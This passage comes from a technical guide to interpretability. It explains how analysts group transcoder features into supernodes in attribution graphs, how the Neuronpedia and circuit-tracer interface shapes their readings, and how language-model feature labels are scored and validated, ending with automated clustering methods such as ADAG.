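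This is a reasonable rule for one prompt, but it has drawbacks. A feature adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, regardless of what activated it. If part of that vector relates to synergy, the feature adds that part here too, even though its supernode is labeled "Michael Jordan". The label also applies to the group, not to each feature in it. For example, the synergy feature could be active in business writing that doesn't mention a basketball player.

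The same feature can therefore belong to different supernodes on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the legal side of the Texas law feature may matter a good deal on other prompts. In a graph for a question about court procedure, an analyst might reasonably put this feature in a "law" supernode.

The mixed group also hides intermediate steps. The model presumably recognises "Michael" first, then the full name, then what the name refers to, and Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to supply the information about Jordan. A single supernode is enough for the claim that the name leads to basketball, but explaining how the model recognises a famous name would require splitting the supernode back into its features.

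### How edges combine

Once the analyst has formed the supernodes, they have to combine the members' edges into arrows between boxes. Adding the edges works well when they have the same sign, but opposite effects can cancel. If a supernode has two members with effects of +0.6 and −0.5 on the same target, the sum is +0.1. The diagram would show a weak positive arrow, or no arrow if the analyst leaves out weak ones, even though one member strongly suppresses the target.

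The inhibition disappears only when the analyst groups the nodes. It is still visible in the pruned graph, because influence ignores signs and pruning would tend to keep both nodes.

The acronym graph contains small examples of the same cancellation. The three members of "Group" have effects of +0.007, −0.005 and −0.011 on the say "DA_" feature. Their magnitudes add up to 0.023, but their net effect is −0.009. This difference hardly matters beside the +0.251 from "Analytics". Two other features with edges to the same target are both labeled "N at the start of acronym". The one in layer 2 has an edge of −0.019, and the one in layer 3 has an edge of +0.019. The published graph leaves both outside its supernodes. Grouping features by label alone would have put these two together, with a combined effect of zero on this target.

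Analysts want the members' effects on a target to share a sign because opposing effects cancel when they are summed. If the signs differ, the analyst can split the supernode into one group that promotes the target and another that suppresses it. This prevents cancellation between members, but some cancellation may already have happened within a single edge, because an edge is a sum over all the linear routes between two features.

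Ameisen and colleagues use a slightly more elaborate calculation for their simplified graphs. Let S be the source supernode, with members s, and T the target supernode, with members t. Then

edge(S → T) = Σₜ [ e(t) × Σₛ A′(s → t) ] ÷ Σₜ e(t).

The inner sum adds the edges from all members of S to one member of T. The outer part averages these sums over the members of T, weighting each by e(t). The paper calls this weight "frac_external", which suggests that it is the fraction of a member's input that comes from outside its own supernode.

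Suppose T has two members. The first gets 90 per cent of its input from outside T, including 40 per cent from S. The second mostly amplifies the first, so it gets only 30 per cent from outside, including 10 per cent from S. The arrow from S to T then has a weight of (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.325, whereas a plain average would give 0.25. The weighting makes sense for chains such as the Copenhagen features, where the later members get most of their input from the earlier ones and would make every outside source look weak in a plain average.

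The weighting does not prevent cancellation. If the edges A′ keep their signs, positive and negative contributions cancel in the inner sum just as they do in plain addition. They can also cancel in the average, as when S promotes one member of T and suppresses another. If A′ contains absolute values instead, the example with +0.6 and −0.5 would give 1.1, and the diagram would have a strong arrow with no indication of whether the effect is positive or negative. Either way, the diagram would not show that one member suppresses the target.

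Diagrams made with the public tools may not follow this formula. The package page for *circuit-tracer*, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists commands for forming, naming and breaking up a supernode, but the list does not explain how the program combines the members' edges. The interface that Ameisen and colleagues released is also a simplified version of the one they used. An analyst should therefore check the individual members' edges before concluding from a missing or faint arrow that one supernode has no effect on another.

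### Clustering and hierarchical dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate grouping features into supernodes. They clustered features by their decoder vectors, which are the vectors that features add to the model's internal state, and separately clustered nodes by the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of all the edge weights. They concluded that no automated method could produce the range of groupings they needed to illustrate their claims about mechanisms.

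The examples above suggest why. Features with similar decoder vectors have similar outputs, so the first approach should suit a group such as say "D_". But there is no reason to expect it to find the "Michael Jordan" supernode, whose members have little in common beyond their relevance to one prompt. The adjacency matrix does take the prompt into account, but a program using it might merge the "Digital" and "Analytics" features because both have positive edges to the say "DA_" feature. The analyst needs to keep them apart because they supply different letters.

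Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand, a process they describe as laborious, somewhat subjective and likely to lose information. They did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to check whether the groupings were sensible. More recent attempts to automate the grouping have worked better. Patel and colleagues report that supernodes from their pipeline are as interpretable as those made by human annotators.

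Another remedy would be to change the transcoder so that the analyst has less to group. Ameisen and colleagues describe current sparse dictionaries as "flat", since all the features are at one level even though some concepts are more general than others. A hierarchical dictionary might have a general feature for saying "during" and, beneath it, narrower features for the contexts in which the word comes next. The analyst could then choose the level that suits the claim. Graphs would also be easier to compare, because the general feature could be active on all twelve "during" prompts.

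They mention two proposals that might help. Both involve sparse autoencoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce a model's internal activity at one point instead of imitating an MLP. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains a series of nested dictionaries. The smallest must reconstruct the activity reasonably well on its own, which encourages its features to stay general, and the larger ones add detail. A meta-autoencoder is trained on the decoder vectors of an existing dictionary's features and learns a smaller set of components that related features share.

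Either method could reduce the grouping that feature splitting makes necessary. Supernodes would probably still be needed, because a fixed hierarchy organises features by what they have in common across many texts. It might put the three "digital" features under one general feature, but it is unlikely to put "synergy" under Michael Jordan.

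## How does an analyst work through a graph on screen?

Analysts do this labeling and grouping in a web browser. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive display for their graphs to follow important paths, return to nodes they had already examined, and see the evidence about a feature only when they needed it. Anthropic released a public version in May 2025 with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) directs newcomers to the Neuronpedia page, where anyone can enter a prompt and explore the resulting graph. It directs researchers who plan more complicated work to the code.

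### The four panes

The largest pane is a map of the pruned graph. The prompt's tokens run from left to right, the model's layers run from bottom to top, and the candidate next tokens are at the top. Clicking a node brings up its details in two other panes. One lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. The other, the feature panel, shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and a label that the analyst can edit. The fourth pane shows the subgraph of nodes the analyst has pinned, with the weighted edges between them.

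The *circuit-tracer* package page lists the controls. An analyst can pin a node by holding Ctrl or Command while clicking it, and can change its label with the "Edit" button. Holding G while clicking several nodes groups them into one supernode, which the analyst can rename by clicking the text below it.

The page's web address records which nodes the analyst pinned and how they grouped and named them, so the analyst can share a finished reading by copying the address. Neuronpedia also has buttons for saving and loading subgraphs. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that researchers can upload graphs made with other software if the files follow Neuronpedia's format. They can then annotate these graphs just as they would the ones Neuronpedia generates.

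### Working backwards from "baloncesto"

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues demonstrated *circuit-tracer* on the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma-2-2B continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). They wanted to know whether the model has separate features for the sport and for the language, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had reported for other models.

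The web address of their saved graph lists 33 pinned nodes. Judging by their positions, four are the output and the prompt tokens "Jordan", "juega" and "al". The other 29 are feature nodes in four named supernodes. The address doesn't show the order the team chose them in, but a session ending with this subgraph could go as follows.

The analyst clicks the output node and looks at the list of nodes that contribute most to it. The analyst must then decide how far down the list to go, because the display has no rule for when a contribution is too small to matter. Next, the analyst opens each feature near the top. Most of these are likely to be in late layers, where the tokens a feature promotes are usually the best evidence of what it does. A feature that promotes the names of several sports has a different role from one that promotes Spanish words on any subject, although both make "baloncesto"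 more likely. If the existing label misses this distinction, the analyst rewrites it. The analyst pins the features that matter to the explanation and leaves the rest on the map.

Next, the analyst clicks a pinned feature and repeats the process with that feature's inputs. Suppose a sports feature on "al" takes much of its input from a feature on "juega". The analyst reads the passages for the "juega" feature, decides whether it concerns playing in general or playing a sport, and pins it if the connection makes sense. The path ends at a token of the prompt, or earlier if it reaches an error node. If it ends at an error node, the analyst can try another path but may have to give up on the prompt. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

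After pinning enough nodes, the analyst groups them. The saved address contains the following groups.

| Supernode | Nodes | Token positions | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| sports | 5 | all on "al" | 19–23 |
| play | 5 | 2 on "juega", 3 on "al" | 6–18 |
| basketball | 6 | 4 on "Jordan", 2 on "al" | 1–21 |
| Spanish / non-English text | 13 | all on "al" | 17–25 |

The table shows some choices that are hard to see in the finished diagram. The "basketball" supernode combines nodes on Jordan's name with nodes on the last word of the prompt, and one feature in layer 21 appears at both positions. This grouping is convenient for a diagram about sport and language, but it puts the start and end of a path in the same box. The diagram therefore has no arrow for the step in which information about Jordan reaches "al". Separate supernodes for the two positions would have shown that step.

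The name "Spanish / non-English text" leaves open whether the features respond to Spanish or to any foreign language. An analyst could find out by giving the model the same sentence in French and checking which of the 13 nodes reappear. The address includes names for the groups but not for individual features, so a visitor has to open a node to judge why it is in the language group.

The last step is steering, in which the team multiplied the activations of the language features by −2 and let the model continue the sentence. It normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA", but with the features suppressed it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The text switched to English but was still about basketball, as the team expected if the sport and the language have separate features.

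To steer the model, the analyst also has to choose a strength, such as −2, and the token positions to steer. The graph does not determine either choice. Every language node in the subgraph is on "al", but the team suppressed the features at all positions except the beginning-of-text token, and kept doing so as the model wrote new words. The graph explains only the next token, so it contains no nodes for the words that follow.

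### What the display settles in advance

The default settings determine much of what the analyst sees. By default, *circuit-tracer* traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer account for 95 per cent of the probability. A feature can therefore appear in the graph because it supports a token other than the most likely one. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the acronym prompt traces back only from "DAG", so the two kinds of graph differ slightly even before pruning.

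Pruning limits which nodes the analyst can click. The package page lists defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, while the example code in the *circuit-tracer* paper uses 0.95 for edges. The analyst can thin the graph further with a control on the map, but has to prune the original graph again with a looser threshold to recover the nodes that pruning removed. The address of the Spanish graph includes a pruning threshold of 0.7, which is stricter than the node default of 0.8. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 halved the number of nodes on the acronym prompt. Anyone who follows the team's link starts with the team's filter as well as its groups, and may not realise that other nodes were available.

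The list of neighbours encourages analysts to follow the strongest direct connections, so they can miss a node that matters through many weaker ones. Suppose the output takes 10 per cent of its input from each of eight features. Each feature takes 15 per cent of its input from node Y and 20 per cent from each of four other nodes, which are different for each feature. Y is fifth on every feature's list of inputs, but its influence on the output is 8 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.12. Each of the eight features has an influence of 0.10 if it affects the output only directly. Pruning would tend to keep Y because it uses influence, but an analyst who opened only the top three or four inputs each time would never reach it.

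The labels an analyst sees also depend on the tool's defaults. A graph viewed with *circuit-tracer* on the analyst's own computer has no machine-written labels, while Neuronpedia shows one when the analyst hovers over a feature. In June 2025, Lin introduced labels that a language model writes from a feature's top activations and promoted tokens, and made them the default for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B's single-layer transcoders. Of the 29 feature nodes that the *circuit-tracer* team grouped in the Spanish graph, 23 are in those layers.

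One of Lin's examples shows how much the displayed label can matter. The older method described feature 5943 in layer 21 as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one calls it "cities". In the public annotation of the Dallas prompt, the analysts put what appears to be the same feature in a supernode called "capital cities / say a capital city". Someone looking for the step that produces a capital could easily have passed over the feature under its older label. They would probably have stopped at "cities", although that label leaves out both "capital" and the feature's role in promoting the next word.

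A plausible label may also discourage the analyst from opening the feature panel. Anyone who relies on the hover text accepts a machine-written label without deciding to trust it.

The public examples may also lead newcomers to overestimate how often the method works. Neuronpedia's menus feature graphs from Anthropic's papers and the *circuit-tracer* project, mostly ones that someone managed to interpret. But Anthropic also published some graphs that it had not yet analysed and invited others to study them.

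These effects on readers are inferences from the design. The *circuit-tracer* paper demonstrates the interface with two case studies and does not test it on users. The future work listed in the joint review includes comparing tools by how long researchers take to get from a new model behaviour to a correct explanation. Such a study could compare the two existing versions by giving some analysts a graph with automatic labels and others the same graph without them.

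### Additions since the release

Neuronpedia added steering to the graph page in August 2025. Before that, analysts had to test supernodes in code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how analysts can now steer a pinned node or a whole supernode from the subgraph pane. They can also search for a feature that is not in the graph, choose a token position and a strength, and add it to the run. Lin reproduced the switch from Austin to Sacramento by adding a California feature to the Dallas prompt in this way.

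The same update introduced graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At first, its prompts could have at most 64 tokens. Long prompts crowd the map, so Neuronpedia added an "Expand" switch that spaces out the tokens in graphs of more than 16 tokens and lets the analyst scroll sideways. This makes nodes easier to select but does not reduce the number the analyst has to read. The joint review treats graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens as an open problem.

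Neuronpedia added the completeness and replacement scores below the subgraph in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, so an analyst can now see how much of the graph the pinned nodes account for. The scores help an analyst notice when a neat diagram covers only a small part of the graph, as the human annotation of the Dallas prompt does. But they could also tempt analysts to pin influential features that explain little.

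The November update also added a "Remix" button, which opens the current prompt for editing and generates a new graph from the edited prompt. This makes it easier to check a label on related prompts, for example by translating the Spanish sentence into French. For Gemma-2-2B, the analyst can switch between single-layer and cross-layer transcoders to see whether a mechanism appears with both.

Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced graphs for Google's Gemma 3 models. They also extended the library to any model in the widely used Transformers collection, provided the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. The user still needs transcoders for the model, which are expensive to train.

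The April 2026 update (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*) added a type of graph from the research group OpenMOSS that represents attention with separate features. These appear on the map as triangles, while transcoder features are circles. When the analyst selects a triangle, the connections pane lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the model's attending from one position to another. The basic graphs have no equivalent. At launch, the new graphs were available only for Qwen3-1.7B, so an analyst could not use them for the Gemma example above.

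By the end of August 2026, Neuronpedia was running circuit tracing on its own software, interp-engine, which Lin (2026) presents in *Introducing* as a faster replacement for general-purpose tools. The menu on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, still dates the circuit tracer's last update to April 2026, and later headlines announce other interpretability tools.

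## How well do language models label single features?

At one minute per feature, labeling all 30 million features in Haiku's largest transcoder would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could describe a million features for about $200. Checking whether the descriptions are right is harder.

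### Predicting activity from a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard approach. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and asked for a short description of the neuron. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

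EleutherAI, Paulo and colleagues' research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'", and the simulator has to apply that description to the text "Stop or don't stop?", treated here as five tokens.

| | Stop | or | don't | stop | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
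| Predicted activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The true activations t average 2 and the predictions p average 4. The correlation is

Σ(t − 2)(p − 4) ÷ √(Σ(t − 2)² × Σ(p − 4)²) = 60 ÷ √(80 × 120) ≈ 0.61.

A description that mentioned "don't" would have led the simulator to predict activity only on the second "stop", for a score of 1. The score would still be 1 if the simulator predicted 5 instead of 10, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

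The broad description loses points here only because the text includes a "stop" that does not activate the feature. On "Please don't stop now" it would score 1. EleutherAI therefore considers simulation biased towards recall, meaning that a description gains more from covering cases where the feature is active than it loses from covering cases where the feature is inactive. The mistaken label "sum = _5" for Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature was too broad in the same way, so it could have scored well.

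The choice of passages also affects the score. Researchers often mix top activations with random passages to save money. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random passages alone, although its features still score higher than the alternatives.

In its announcement of the neuron work, OpenAI said the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and even GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Part of the problem was the neurons themselves, since a polysemantic neuron may have no good short description. Explanations of neurons in layer 10 scored 0.147 on average, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, alternately writing a description and adjusting the combination to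 raise its score. Explanations of the resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a value for every token. A sparse feature is inactive on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a good description should mainly let a reader judge whether the feature is active at all. They proposed two tests that take less compute and require only yes-or-no answers.

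In detection, the scorer reads the description and several passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5 on both. With Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

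A description can score well on detection by identifying the right kind of passage without making clear which token matters, and on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens without being specific about their context. For example, one description of a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could easily accept a marked "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because most passages contain such a verb.

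Fuzzing can also be too easy. Another feature was described as web addresses containing query parameters, and this description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from marked ordinary words in fuzzing, while in simulation it had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature.

Both new tests include passages where the feature is inactive, so in principle they can expose a label that is too broad. But those passages are usually chosen at random, and most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the text. Few random passages would contain "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" would still score well. Paulo and colleagues suggest using harder passages, taken from text that activates features with similar decoder vectors.

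### Human and machine labels

Ameisen and colleagues remarked that human labels were generally more reliable, but gave no figures. Paulo and colleagues had measured the difference, using human descriptions of 100 features. The table shows median scores.

| Source of description | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
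| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The human descriptions did clearly better on simulation, which requires more detail, but no better on detection or fuzzing. These results don't necessarily contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who needed labels that helped them understand particular graphs. But Paulo and colleagues measured how well a description predicted activity across general text, with a language model as the judge.

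To check the judge, people also rated how well 81 descriptions fitted passages that activated the features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores therefore partly track human judgement, but a person could easily disagree with the judge about a single feature.

Much stronger models are now available, but there seems to be no comparison of their labels with human labels for single features. Patel and colleagues' 2026 comparison with human annotators concerns supernodes. Other recent work uses language models both to write labels and to check them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote each feature's description from 10 documents and then tried to predict how strongly 50 documents activated the feature.

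In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to describe features, including the models' own. Models explained their own features better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable.

The passages shown to the explainer can matter about as much as the choice of model. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top activations all concerned buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A description based on those passages scored 0.74 on detection. A description based on examples from the feature's whole range of activity also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. But the broader sample can hide a pattern. For a feature about food, it led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, while the top activations led to a description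 about food that scored 0.89.

### Describing what a feature promotes

Lin developed Neuronpedia's np_max-act-logits method mainly because older methods often missed "say X" features, whose activating tokens may have nothing in common. The method gives the explainer three kinds of evidence: the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, the tokens that come right after them, and the tokens that the feature most promotes. If the tokens that come right after share a pattern, the explainer labels the feature "say [the pattern]".

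The list of promoted tokens can reveal what a feature does when the list of following tokens doesn't, and vice versa. The feature that Neuronpedia relabeled "cities" got that label from its promoted tokens. For another feature, in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8, but an 8 followed the most active token in every passage, so the new method labeled it "say 8". The older method had labeled it "citation numbers", even when using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

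The method also calls for very short labels, such as "sounds" in place of a 23-word description, which suits a crowded graph. Lin acknowledges that working from lists of tokens could miss subtle patterns in longer passages, though no clear example had turned up by June 2025. A feature like Haiku's "_6 + _9" might be one. Both the following tokens and the promoted tokens would be numbers ending in 5, so the method would probably produce the label "say _5" and miss the 6 and the 9.

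Another approach describes a feature by what happens when someone amplifies it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words associated with reputation. The description based on the passages that activate it scored only 0.6 on detection, because those passages shared no simple property.

Researchers tested descriptions of a feature's effects by amplifying the feature and letting the model write up to eight tokens. They then measured how much the amplification raised the probability that a second model, after reading the text, assigned to the description. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. A feature with a low fuzzing score may therefore have a clear meaning but need a description of its effects on the model's output.

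*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes testing each description against both the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs the feature affects. Descriptions based on output were often more abstract than those based on input, and combining the methods gave the best results on both tests. An analyst who plans to steer a feature especially needs to know how it affects output, which a list of activating passages may not reveal.

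More recent systems let the language model run its own tests. OpenAI had already raised scores in 2023 by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising its explanation based on the neuron's activity on them. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) runs Python code to generate, refine and rank hypotheses about features in Gemma-2-2B. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a description of a polysemantic neuron into separate meanings and revises them using the neuron's activity. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) describes how a feature turns a pattern in the input into an effect on the output.

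Agents could overcome the main limitation of a fixed set of passages because they can write text that would prove a label wrong. An agent that suspected "sum = _5" could try 47 + 48 and find the feature inactive. But it would first have to think of that alternative, which experienced researchers initially failed to do.

### High scores from untrained models

A high score means that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring features from models that had learned little or nothing.

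They used models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | Weights of the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
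| Randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the score curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to chance. The scores separated trained and randomised models better at smaller sizes, in line with earlier work on single-layer models.

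A trained autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe even in an untrained model, but this depends on training the autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues scored an autoencoder with random weights on a trained model, and it reached 0.55 on fuzzing, against 0.76 for a trained autoencoder. The scores can therefore be used to detect an autoencoder that has learned nothing.

An autoencoder can learn interpretable features from an untrained model because the model still receives information about the text. Each occurrence of "papers" enters the model as the same vector, and random layers can preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to learn a "papers" feature. Heap and colleagues found one in the Step 0 version of the largest model, and Llama plausibly described it as relating to academic papers, court documents and other written material. In the control, "papers" has a different vector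 each time, so the autoencoder has no consistent signal to learn.

Some of the labels for features in untrained models were much worse. In layer 28 of a randomised model, one feature responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Llama described it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts, a description that could apply to almost any passage.

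Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. In the randomised models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained model, activity became more spread out in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens yet had accurate descriptions. Such features are better evidence of learned abstraction than a high average score is.

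How much this matters to someone reading an attribution graph depends on the feature. A high score for the label "digital" on an early feature confirms that the feature detects the word, but a feature in an untrained model might do that too. A label such as "antonym" implies that the model has learned a relation between words. A high score for either label doesn't show that the model uses the feature to produce its answer. To show that, the analyst needs the graph's edges and experiments on the model.

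Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models. They tested only Pythia models, and they studied autoencoders rather than the transcoders used for attribution graphs.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) strengthened the concern in a follow-up study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used trained models but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In some versions, they fixed the vectors that features write, or the weights that determine when features are active, at random values. In another, they let the vectors move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues' test with random directions showed that a similar objection applies to human readers.

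Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models under different conditions. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean all of it did. They treat a share below 0.5 as poor.

For detection, the values were 0.75 and 0.85 when only the explainer model changed, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with new passages from the same collection. For fuzzing, they were just 0.24 and 0.27 when only the wording of the descriptions changed. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings. The two studies used different models and passages, which may explain some of the difference. The values are also low if the features have similar scores to begin with,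 because small random changes then make up most of the variation.

Average scores were much steadier. Mean detection scores for one of the models ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. An average may therefore be useful for describing a whole dictionary, but a single label's score is a weak reason to trust that label.

Researchers still rely on average scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for a model designed to have interpretable neurons and 0.565 for a small conventional one, and also examines 20 neurons by hand. Both models are trained, so Heap and colleagues' result does not invalidate the comparison. But the scores alone do not show how many of the neurons simply detect particular tokens.

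### General labels and roles on one prompt

These methods all try to describe how a feature behaves across text in general. A person reading an attribution graph needs to know what the feature contributes on one prompt, which may require a different label.

The feature in the Michael Jordan graph that responds more strongly to "synergy" is an extreme case. Suppose 100 passages activate it, of which 90 contain "synergy" and 10 mention Jordan. A detection test adds 100 passages that contain neither and do not activate it. The label "synergy" would classify 190 of the 200 passages correctly, a score of 0.95. The label "Michael Jordan" would classify only 110 correctly, a score of 0.55, even though it is the one that explains why the feature is in the graph.

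The three "digital" features in the acronym graph pose a similar problem. Their role on that prompt is "starts with D", but they are inactive on most other words beginning with D, so an automated method would have no basis for giving them that label.

General labels are also less reliable when a feature is weakly active on the prompt. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on top activations were less accurate on passages where the feature was less active. np_max-act-logits also starts from top activations, so a graph may display a label that fits the feature's strongest examples much better than it fits the prompt.

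To describe a feature's role, an analyst or a language model has to consider which tokens and features activated it on the prompt, and which later nodes it affected. Detection and fuzzing cannot test this description, because it covers only that prompt. The analyst can test it by replacing Jordan with another athlete and checking whether the feature stays active, or by suppressing the feature and checking whether "basketball" becomes less likely.

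Analysts can also more easily fit a role label to the explanation they already have in mind. Showing both labels, as in "synergy (here: Michael Jordan)", would let readers see where the analyst has departed from the feature's usual meaning.

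## Can software form the supernodes?

Analysts group features into supernodes by their role on a particular prompt, which a feature's general label often doesn't describe, so grouping is harder to automate than labeling. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering in 2025 but went back to grouping by hand. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and exploring their graphs, describes features automatically, but users still have to define the clusters.

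Two systems from 2026 automate the grouping as well. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues measure which parts of the prompt activate each unit and which answers it supports, then cluster units with similar measurements. Patel and colleagues give a language model written descriptions of the features and ask it to group them.

### Clustering by causes and effects

ADAG takes a set of related prompts, such as questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. Most experiments used MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method could also use transcoder features. On each prompt, ADAG keeps the neurons that contribute more than 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. It then calculates two lists of numbers for each neuron, which together form the neuron's attribution profile.

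One list, the input attribution, has a number for each token of the prompt. ADAG multiplies the token's input vector by the gradient of the neuron's activation, which gives the part of the activation that traces back to that token. The other list, the output contribution, has a number for each candidate next token. Each number is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of that token's logit. A neuron that detects Dallas might have most of its input attribution on "Dallas" and contribute positively to "Austin" and "Texas". Both lists include effects that pass through other neurons, so they are less prone to locality bias than highlighted tokens and logit effects.

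ADAG compares two neurons on a prompt by calculating the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of values in two lists and ignores how large the values are overall. It is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one mainly supports "Austin" and the other mainly suppresses it. Their input similarity is 0.9 and their output similarity is −0.4. The plain mean is 0.25, which would count them as somewhat alike. ADAG instead sets negative similarities to 0 and takes the harmonic mean of the two values a and b:

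2ab ÷ (a + b) = (2 × 0.9 × 0) ÷ (0.9 + 0) = 0.

The harmonic mean is low unless both values are high. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas the plain mean is 0.5. Two neurons therefore need both similar causes and similar effects to count as alike. This formalizes Ameisen and colleagues' preference for supernodes whose members affect each target in the same direction.

ADAG averages the result over all the prompts on which both neurons survived pruning, and gives a similarity of 0 to neurons that never appeared together. It then uses spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network, to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The researchers chose the number of groups, 64 for the capitals questions and 256 for addition, and give no rule for choosing it.

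The clusters are hard to judge because, as Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the field has no standard clustering method to compare against. Arora and colleagues used three measures. The first is how much the clusters vary in size, since a single huge cluster would be useless. The second is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when units are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. The third is the share of pairs within clusters whose effects on the candidate tokens are all opposite. The table gives their results for 64 clusters on the capitals questions.

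| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette score | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean, negatives set to 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| K-means on the two lists joined together | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

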